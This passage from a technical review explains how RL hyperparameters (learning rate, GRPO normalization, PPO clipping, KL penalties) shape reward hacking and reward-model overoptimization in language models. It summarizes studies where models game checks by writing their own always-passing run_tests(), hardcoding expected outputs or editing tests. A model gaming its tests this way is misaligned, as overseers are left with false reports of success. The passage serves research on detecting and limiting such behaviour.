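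Once the exploit appears, the learning rate α determines how much one lucky sample matters. In the one-parameter model, suppose the exploit starts at 1%, honest attempts always fail, and training uses groups of eight outputs. With the group scoring described below, one exploit in a group raises its frequency to about 1.4% if α = 1 and to about 22% if α = 10. (Values of α for real networks are far smaller, since thousands of parameters move together.) The next group then has an 11% chance of containing another exploit at the smaller rate and an 86% chance at the larger one. The average push over many steps is similar, but large steps make the outcome depend more on early luck. Small steps still lead to the same outcome if no honest behaviour competes with the exploit, but if one does, an early jump could decide which behaviour wins.

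GRPO, the algorithm mentioned in the previous section, scores each output against others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and, in its usual form, divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If one output in a group of eight passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the pass gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets −0.38. In a group where half the outputs pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages for a pass would be 0.875 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. A single pass in a group of size G gets an advantage of √(G−1), which is 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for 64.

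Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. This helps when the success is an honest fix to a hard bug, but if the model can't fix the bug, the only successes are exploits. Adam cancels any change in the overall size of the gradient, but the difference in weight between groups remains.

### When a rare behaviour takes off

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often RL teaches a rare behaviour that earns more reward than the usual one. In their text puzzles, a familiar tool normally opens an obstacle, but sometimes the rule has changed and only another tool works. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million scripted games, controlling how often the games showed a player switching tools at the right moment, and then applied GRPO without a KL penalty. Switching tools is correct behaviour,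 not an exploit, but both are uncommon outputs that earn a high reward, so the results bear on how exploits spread.

Almost every run learned to switch for either all nine tested rules or none. The best predictor of the outcome was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, computed from the model before RL. The chance of learning to switch was 10% at about 10 expected groups, 50% at about 35, and 90% at about 80.

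The team then changed the recipe in twelve ways, including raising and lowering the learning rate by factors of two and four, and repeated seven tests under each recipe, for 910 runs in all. With a lower learning rate, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups for the exploit to spread. This is roughly what we would expect if a lower learning rate only delays the exploit, since the model needs more steps when each one is smaller. Plain gradient ascent, without Adam's rescaling, also needed two to three times as many groups.

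A KL penalty with β = 1, far above common values, raised the requirement by only about half. The study counted a run as successful if the probability of switching rose by more than 0.05 on most of the rules, so this result describes how easily the behaviour starts to spread, not how common it becomes. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation also raised the requirement by about half, although extra weight on rare successes would be expected to speed up their spread. The study does not isolate a reason.

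When the scripted games showed the switch in at most one in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL cut its already small probability by between a quarter and a half. But at the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch with four or eight times as much training, close to the 15.1 that the count predicted. Of 30 runs that had failed to learn the switch, 21 learned it when training continued. So an exploit that fails to spread in a short, slow run may still spread in a longer one. The figure of 35 groups is specific to these puzzles, so it isn't a sound basis for setting a safe training length for a coding model.

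### PPO's limit on each update

PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch of outputs and limits how far they can move the model. For each sampled token, it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced the batch. If the token has a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once this ratio passes 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. The token then contributes no gradient, so the batch no longer directly pushes its probability higher. A token with a negative advantage likewise stops contributing gradient once the ratio falls below 1 − ε.

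Clipping the probability ratio at 1.2 slows an exploit but doesn't limit how common it can eventually become. If an exploit depends on one token whose odds grow by 20% with every batch, it goes from one in 10,000 outputs to half of them in about 51 batches. If it depends on ten uncertain tokens that can each grow by 20%, the whole exploit can grow about sixfold per batch and reach half of outputs in five or six batches. The ratio can also exceed 1.2, because gradients from other tokens move shared parameters.

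With a low learning rate, the ratios stay close to 1 and clipping has no effect. When α is large, clipping prevents some of the sudden jumps described above. Even then, it has no effect if the algorithm takes only one gradient step per batch, because the two models are still identical at that step and every ratio equals 1. The GRPO runs in the puzzle study took one step per batch, so clipping did not limit them.

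### When the step size changes the outcome

The evidence so far suggests that a lower learning rate mostly delays an exploit. The clearest evidence that it can do more comes from Li and colleagues, who built an environment small enough to calculate every output probability exactly. Their prompts are the 64 multiplication problems with factors from 2 to 9, and the possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings. The checking program accepts the correct answer and, for each prompt, one chosen wrong answer. They varied how many prompts share the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the checker's total number of errors fixed. A wrong answer accepted on every prompt resembles editing the tests, which works on any bug, while one accepted on a single prompt resembles a gap in one test suite.

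The model is a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. After supervised training, it answered correctly 44% of the time, and its average hack share across prompts was 12.8%. The researchers then ran 400 steps of Adam with exact gradients and no KL penalty, using five learning rates and ten random seeds. The table shows how far the hack share moved from its starting value.

| Learning rate | Wrong answer accepted on one prompt | Wrong answer accepted on all prompts | Final proxy reward, all prompts |
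|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 points | −5.1 points | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 points | +2.8 points | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 points | +60.0 points | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 points | +86.9 points | 1.000 |
| 0.03 | +33.1 points | +65.1 points | 0.319 (diverged) |

At every learning rate, the hack share ended higher when all prompts accepted the same wrong answer than when only one prompt did. At a learning rate of 0.0003, training reduced the hack share in both cases. At 0.003, it reduced the hack share in the one-prompt case, but in the all-prompt case the hack spread to most rewarded outputs. At 0.01, the hack share rose in both cases, and accuracy in the one-prompt case fell to 27.5%.

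The lower hack share at a learning rate of 0.0003 is hard to explain as delay. The final proxy reward was already 0.997, so gradient flow would have moved the model little further. A rate ten times higher ended with nearly the same proxy reward but a hack share about 65 points higher. The experiment does not completely separate the effect of step size from that of total distance travelled, because every run had 400 steps and Adam can keep moving parameters after the gradients have become small. Still, the low-rate runs were close to convergence and had reached a different solution.

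The proxy reward would not have revealed the hacking. Three of the learning rates scored almost perfectly when all prompts accepted the same wrong answer, so a developer choosing by reward could have picked any of them. Li and colleagues report results for a learning rate of 0.001, the smallest whose final reward came within 0.001 of the best. At that rate, the average hack share rose from 2.5% when one prompt accepted the wrong answer to 16.0% when all did, and true accuracy fell from 97.4% to 84.0%. When all prompts accepted the wrong answer, final hack shares ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten seeds.

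The paper traces the effect of sharing to the model's parameters, which all prompts share. Training makes a wrong answer more likely on prompts where it passes and less likely on prompts where it fails, and each prompt's influence is proportional to how often the model gives the answer there. In a simplified version of the argument, the answer becomes more common when the share of its probability that falls on prompts where it passes exceeds the model's current pass rate. Because the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can become more common early and less common later. Large steps may change the model too much in the early phase for the later phase to reverse, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

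To check that shared parameters were responsible, the team gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer. The number of prompts accepting the wrong answer then had almost no effect on the hack share, and when every prompt accepted it, accuracy ended at 95.9%. Larger steps could still increase hacking without shared parameters. In a version with separate parameters for each prompt, the hack share rose by about 16 points at the highest learning rate tested with Adam, whether one prompt or all accepted the wrong answer. With plain gradient ascent, the same policy's hack share fell at every learning rate tested.

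When every prompt accepted the wrong answer, the hack share rose by 62 points at a learning rate of 0.001 under sampled GRPO with groups of eight and division by the standard deviation. With exact gradients at the same rate, it rose by 3 points. A learning rate that looks safe under one recipe can therefore be unsafe under another. The two setups differ in both sampling and normalization, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

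Fixing a shared error also helped more at the higher learning rate. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the checking program that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed a wrong answer that the program accepted for every prompt, and the other removed wrong answers particular to single prompts. True accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second at a learning rate of 0.001, and 38 points higher at 0.003.

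Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem. When only one prompt accepted each wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced the hack share by 10 points. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed that whole reduction and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. As the filter result predicts, the penalty pulled the model back towards the mix of passing answers in its starting model, which served as the reference. A penalty helps only if the reference model's mix is better than the one training would reach without it.

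This is a toy setting with two-digit answers, and the researchers planted the wrong answers during supervised training. They propose that results on larger models disagree partly because some studies involve exploits that work everywhere, such as the edited tests in *Countdown-Code*, while others involve errors specific to one task. No one has yet measured how general these exploits are in the larger models. If the pattern carries over, a lower learning rate should help most against general-purpose exploits, which are also the ones a coding model could use most often.

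### Takeover times in coding models

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the best measurements on realistic tasks, from 325 RL runs on programming problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In its main environment, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show that function, so a model can write its own version that always passes. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. The 4-billion-parameter runs in this environment lasted about 190 steps on average, so an exploit that reached onset did so within a few hundred updates.

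The default learning rate was 0.00007, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Lowering the rate markedly changed when onset occurred. One of the eight recipes used to test the researchers' forecasts had a rate of 0.00003, and on it both the forecast and a simple estimate from five real runs had zero error. They count a run that never reaches onset as reaching it at the last step, so the exploit most likely did not take over any of the low-rate runs before they ended. It might still have spread in longer runs.

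Their simulator, SimHack, indirectly supports the idea that a lower learning rate only delays an exploit. It tracks the probability of correct answers and hacks on each training problem, and estimates from a few low-compute runs how success on one problem changes behaviour on the others. It predicts the effect of a different learning rate by multiplying each change by the ratio of the two rates, which is close to the small-step assumption that α only rescales time. After fitting on ten runs of the small model, it predicted the typical onset for the larger one with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs. It also reproduced the shift in onset when only the learning rate changed. Scaling the updates was therefore a fair approximation in the range they tested, with no sign of the reversals that Li and colleagues found.

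Other parts of the recipe also moved the onset. A higher hack rate before RL did not always lead to an earlier takeover, and repeated runs of the same recipe could differ a lot. Increasing the number of outputs per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 tended to bring the onset forward. These coding runs kept the number of problems per step the same, so they generated more outputs in total, which gave the exploit more chances to appear. The puzzle study found the opposite pattern, with groups of 256 learning the rare switch in 1 of 10 runs and groups of 4 or 16 in 9 of 10, but it held the total number of attempts fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups.

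The order of the problems also affected the onset. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, led to an earlier onset than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few honest solutions are available to compete with an exploit. Four orderings that they designed and then selected using the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard ones, and gave slightly more correct solutions before the takeover. Reordering the problems achieved this delay without the general slowdown in learning that a lower α brings.

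In a second environment, the model saw the example tests and was asked for minimal code. At the start, flawed solutions that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and solutions that hardcoded the expected outputs were much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate. Hardcoding is a single habit that works on many problems, like the wrong answer that every prompt accepts in the multiplication task, whereas the flaws in the other solutions differ from problem to problem. This also explains why an exploit's frequency before training is a poor guide to when it takes over, and why a developer who wants to forecast the takeover to decide when to stop has to model the training process too.

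## What happens to true quality as a model moves further from its reference model?

Takeover times measure how quickly an exploit spreads, but a developer who sets a KL budget also needs to know how each extra nat of divergence affects output quality. Researchers study this by plotting true reward against KL divergence from the reference model. In most experiments the curve rises to a peak and then falls. If the position of the peak were predictable, the developer could use it to decide how much divergence to allow.

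### A large reward model in place of human judges

Measuring each point on such a curve with people is expensive because it takes many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for validation.

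The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on human demonstrations. The team optimized it against each proxy using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. They added a KL penalty to PPO in only one experiment, where it acted like early stopping. In best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, the policy draws n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimization. The researchers then scored the results with the gold model, on a scale where the starting policy averages zero.

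The paper prints the winning responses to one prompt, a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30 it was a sentence about stirring liquids, which scored −0.15, and from n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55. The proxy score never fell as n increased. Gold scores on single prompts rise and fall like this, and the curves become smooth only after averaging over many prompts. The gold model can also be wrong, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao et al. say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

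### Two formulas and their peaks

The curves take a simpler form when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence. If training changes the policy by a small amount δ, the reward changes roughly in proportion to δ and the KL divergence in proportion to δ², so reward should at first grow in proportion to √KL. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an approximately linear relation between √KL and the reward model's score during training.

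Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

RL: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measured curves separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how fast true reward initially rises, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise. They are different from the learning rate α and the KL penalty coefficient β.

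Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so

d = α / (2β)

and the gain at the peak is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For RL, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gain at the peak is β · exp(α/β − 1). The table shows how much of the peak gain a policy has at other distances. These shares are the same whatever the values of α and β.

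| KL divergence, relative to the KL at the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | RL: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 53% | 68% |
| 0.25 times | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 times | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 83% | 92% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

The peak in true quality is broad. A developer who stops at half or double the KL divergence where quality peaks loses less than a fifth of the maximum gain, so a rough estimate of the peak is often enough. Larger overshoots lose much more, especially under best-of-n. At four times the peak's KL, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while RL still has 61% of its gain.

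The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL formula is less certain. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, which can't be right, and the researchers kept it only because the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. It describes the middle and the decline of the curve better than the start. The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, but no formula the researchers tried fitted it well.

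### What moves the peak

True quality declined more slowly with larger proxy reward models. For RL, the fitted α was nearly the same for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. The RL peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), so raising α/β by 1 multiplies the d at which quality peaks by 2.7 and the KL by 7.4.

Above about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size also improved with more preference data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Below that, they did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences, and optimizing against them brought little improvement. Four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons left it unchanged.

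Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. One might have expected a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. The experiment covered only two sizes, so a trend could still appear over a wider range.

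Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the setup with open models and found another way to reduce the decline in true quality. They trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, and rewarded each response with the lowest of the five scores. Under best-of-n, the decline disappeared, even when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. Under PPO without a KL penalty, it shrank but did not disappear.

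### Why the curve turns down

Random noise in the proxy does not by itself explain a decline in true quality. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores then selects partly for true reward and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average. Whatever the variances, the average true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not fall.

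Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to a different kind of error, which appears when optimization moves the policy's outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is good in general, and optimization then makes answers longer than is useful. They interpret the β term in the formulas as mostly reflecting this kind of error, and the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score as the effect of noise.

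Whether true quality rises and then falls depends on the error in the proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of inference-time optimization methods, including best-of-n. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every output correctly, so selecting by it cannot produce a systematic decline. It adds that the 2025 analysis holds under stated conditions and also allows for steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement.

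Pass-or-fail rewards are another exception. The filter result implies that honest fixes become more common on every bug as the pass rate at the optimum rises. With a test suite, any decline in true quality must therefore come from the path that training takes, as in the simulations by Moya and colleagues.

The formulas also come from models that were too weak to manipulate the reward on purpose, and Gao and his co-authors caution that the trends may break down once models can. A smooth curve fitted at low KL might not predict when a policy will learn to override its checker, as the models in *Countdown-Code* did.

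### Why RL spends more KL than best-of-n

Best-of-n and RL reach their peaks at very different KL divergences. The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and let u be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the best of n samples has density n · u^(n−1). The logarithm of this density, averaged over the best-of-n distribution, is

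log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because E[log u] is −1/n. The divergence is therefore about log n − 1 when n is large, and adding one nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, best-of-12,500 reached only 8.4 nats, while most PPO runs went up to about 150. Reaching 150 nats with best-of-n would take more than 10^65 samples per prompt.

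Under RL, each update starts from the policy the previous one produced, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of this growth need not increase reward. Suppose a coding model makes 100 independent choices of style in each patch, such as how to name a variable, and training happens to shift each of them from an even split to 90–10. Each shift adds about 0.37 nats, and together they add 37 nats without affecting whether the patch passes. The one-in-10,000 exploit needs only 9.2 nats to appear in every patch.

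A given KL divergence can therefore mean a harmless change of style or a complete takeover by reward hacking, and it isn't a reliable way to compare how much optimization different methods have applied. Within one method, plots against KL still show clear trends and consistent peaks. Gao and his colleagues found that best-of-n and RL look far more alike when gold reward is plotted against the proxy score. RL started with a larger gap between the two scores but peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n did. A developer who looked only at KL could wrongly conclude that RL overoptimizes later, when it moves further from the reference model for the same proxy reward.

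The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper limit and not the exact value, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, which is usual for long free-form answers. With a pass-or-fail reward, many responses tie, and the error can be large. If a coding model edits the tests once in 10,000 attempts and no honest attempt passes, best-of-10,000 selects the exploit 63% of the time. The formula gives 8.2 nats, but the true divergence is about 5.2.

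### The same curve without a reward model

By 2024, many developers were using methods that skip the separate reward model, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β for the reward gives r = β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO treats this expression as the reward and trains the policy to score the preferred response above the rejected one in each human comparison.

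Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimization in DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of the penalty coefficient for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell under all three methods, though IPO was less prone to the decline. Runs with a loose KL limit often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse.

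The RL formula by Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in √KL, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The data therefore support a curve in √KL that rises and then falls, but do not settle its exact shape.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, policy size mattered. Under the same settings, the smallest model moved furthest from its reference model and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to overoptimization. A likely reason is that the policy is also the reward model in these methods, so a larger policy is also a better reward model.

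A small example from the paper shows how the decline can arise without a separate proxy to exploit. There are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one comparison that prefers A to B and another that prefers B to A. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. It is therefore just as low for a policy that splits its outputs evenly between A and B as for one that nearly always produces C, which nobody judged, and is otherwise equally likely to produce A or B. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the same problem can arise there. In a toy model with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

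### How much KL the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows like

√(min{log M, K})

A larger KL budget K helps only until K reaches about log M, and more data helps only if K is large enough for the model to benefit from it.

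The theory treats optimization as a choice among many possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. For any policy and any way of using the comparisons, the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments.

The K term comes from the KL budget. A policy that has no information about the rewards earns the average. With a budget of K nats, it can concentrate on a subset of responses that it originally produced with probability e^(−K). Even if it found the best such subset, the average reward there would be at most σ√(2K) above the mean, because high values of a bell curve are rare. For K = 6.9, which corresponds to the best response in 1,000, the limit is 3.7 standard deviations.

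The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about the rest, so their expected quality is just the average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of that many draws from a normal distribution is no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

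Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses shows that a gain of this order is achievable. This uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking, from which the policy can pick the best relevant response. The guaranteed gain has log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). For large M, this logarithm is about half as large, so the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of about √2. Noisy labels give the same rate with a smaller constant.

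The bell-curve assumption matters, since *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3. The researchers drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and paired them to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, adding whole prompts at a time. They then applied best-of-n at many values of n to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

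For the smallest proxy, this peak reward followed √log M closely, with an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. For the larger proxies, the √log M fits had R² values between 0.970 and 0.989. These fell to between 0.947 and 0.963 when the team added noise by flipping about a third of the labels. The results were almost the same when the team replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by exp(r/β) and so approximates the optimum of a KL penalty.

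There is strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact form of that growth. Log M fitted nearly as well as √log M, with an R² of 0.990 for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart over this range because √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6. The gold rewards were not exactly normally distributed, so the law may hold beyond its assumptions. Nobody trained a policy in these experiments, and the judge was again a model, not a person.

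Based on their theory, Aouad and colleagues advise raising the KL budget K in step with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons in the dataset, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Since p is at most 1, the budget under this rule is at most log M. For 300,000 comparisons, that limit is about 12.6 nats, and ten times more data raises it by 2.3 nats.

| Comparisons (M) | KL budget, log M (nats) | Limit on the gain, √(2 log M), in standard deviations |
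|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| 3,000,000 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the limit on the gain by only about 9%. If only 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the budget for 300,000 comparisons falls from 12.6 nats to 8.0. The constants are also uncertain. With p = 1, the upper limit stops rising at 13.3 nats, while the construction that guarantees a gain uses only 6.7.

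The experiments do not test the budget rule directly. The largest n, 8,192, corresponds to about 8 nats, which is log M for only 3,000 comparisons. The experiments show how the peak reward grows with data, but not whether the peak lies near log M nats for larger datasets. In the theory, true reward levels off beyond the recommended budget. It does not fall, because the theory's ideal proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy further never lowers the true reward on average. The fall in measured curves must come from trained reward models that are worse than this ideal, so the amount of true reward lost by exceeding the budget depends on the proxy.

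The rule has two limits as a guard against reward hacking. It assumes that the policy uses its KL budget as efficiently as best-of-n does, so a PPO run whose divergence comes mostly from changes in style would need more than 12.6 nats for the same gain. And a budget of log M nats is large enough for the policy to use an exploit in every response if the exploit's starting frequency is one in M or higher. At M = 300,000 this includes the one-in-10,000 exploit, which needs 3.4 nats less than the budget allows.

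### Retraining the reward model in rounds

If the decline occurs because the policy leaves the range that the reward model knows, developers can collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs and train a new reward model. The RL formula predicts how much this should help. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

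k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

At a fixed distance d, k rounds add βd log k to the gain. The peak moves to d = k · exp(α/β − 1), so two rounds would double both the distance and the gain at the peak compared with one round, and quadruple the KL divergence there. Gao and colleagues derived this extra gain and warned that it can only hold up to some maximum number of rounds.

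*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds on a policy of 410 million parameters, with proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds it stayed positive at high KL divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original model. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round and the trade-off between reward and KL improved, although most methods gained little after the third round. The formula predicts roughly this slowing at a fixed distance, since log k grows by 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth.

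The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together. This was most useful between 50 and 200 nats, well above the budgets in the table, which again suggests that PPO uses KL less efficiently than the theory assumes. Part of the benefit comes from having more data, which would also help in a single round. But training on only the latest round's comparisons also clearly beat the first round, so fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs help too. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, at least with the smaller proxies.

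Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. The formula instead assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. When Wolf and colleagues continued training in this way, the policy overoptimized early and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models were new. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after long training. An intermediate method, which starts each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result, improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

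Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every method. In each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores first moved closer together, then separated again at high KL divergence, once the policy had moved past the outputs that round's reward model was trained on.

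## Do KL penalties reduce reward hacking in experiments?

Most of the curves in the previous section came from runs without a KL penalty. In theory, adding one limits how common an exploit can become if the penalty coefficient β is large enough relative to the exploit's reward advantage. In experiments that compare training with and without the penalty, the size of the benefit varies. Much of this variation may come from differences in β and in how often the starting model already does the task honestly.

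### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, and repeated the run with several KL penalties. Under the stronger penalties, the policy's KL divergence levelled off instead of growing throughout training, and its gold score levelled off earlier too. But at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A penalized run followed the same curve as an unpenalized one but stopped advancing partway along it, so they compared the penalty to early stopping.

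Penalized runs did reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence. This is expected in theory, because the optimum under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence. The penalty discourages changes that don't raise the proxy score, such as the harmless shifts of style described earlier, so more of the divergence goes towards raising it. The theory doesn't guarantee a higher true reward, and in these runs the gold score was no higher. The gap between the two scores therefore widened, which is why the team left the penalty out of its other experiments.

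A short calculation shows how β decides where such a run comes to rest. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and suppose that the proxy score is s · d for some constant s, which is roughly how it behaved at high divergence. The penalized objective is then

s · d − β · d²

This is highest at d = s/(2β), or a KL divergence of s²/(4β²). Halving β therefore quadruples the divergence at which the run settles. With the RL curve from the previous section, a β half the ideal size leaves the policy with 61% of the best possible gain in gold reward, while a β twice the ideal size leaves it with 85%. A developer who is unsure of the right value loses less by choosing a penalty that is too strong. (The calculation ignores the small rise in the proxy score that the penalty itself causes.)

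The researchers warned that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default PPO settings and tested only one policy size and one proxy size in this experiment. PPO also limits each update, which makes the KL divergence from the starting model grow much more slowly even without an explicit penalty. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the researchers did not know why. The experiment therefore compared PPO's limit alone with PPO's limit plus a penalty, and an algorithm without that limit might benefit more from a penalty.

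Lambert takes a more favourable view in a textbook, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. If so, a penalized policy must have a higher true reward, or a smaller gap between proxy and true reward, than an unpenalized policy that has moved equally far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found no difference in true reward and a larger gap with the penalty. Later experiments better support a weaker claim, that a penalty can produce a better model by the end of training, but they compare finished models that may have moved different distances from their starting points.

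### Where a penalty helped

The results most favourable to KL penalties come from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although the paper proposes a replacement for them. Its experiments used Qwen2.5 models and a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

In one set of experiments, the models learned to follow general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged how often each policy's responses beat a set of reference responses. The researchers searched for the best KL penalty strength at each model size and used early stopping in every run, based on the win rate during training.

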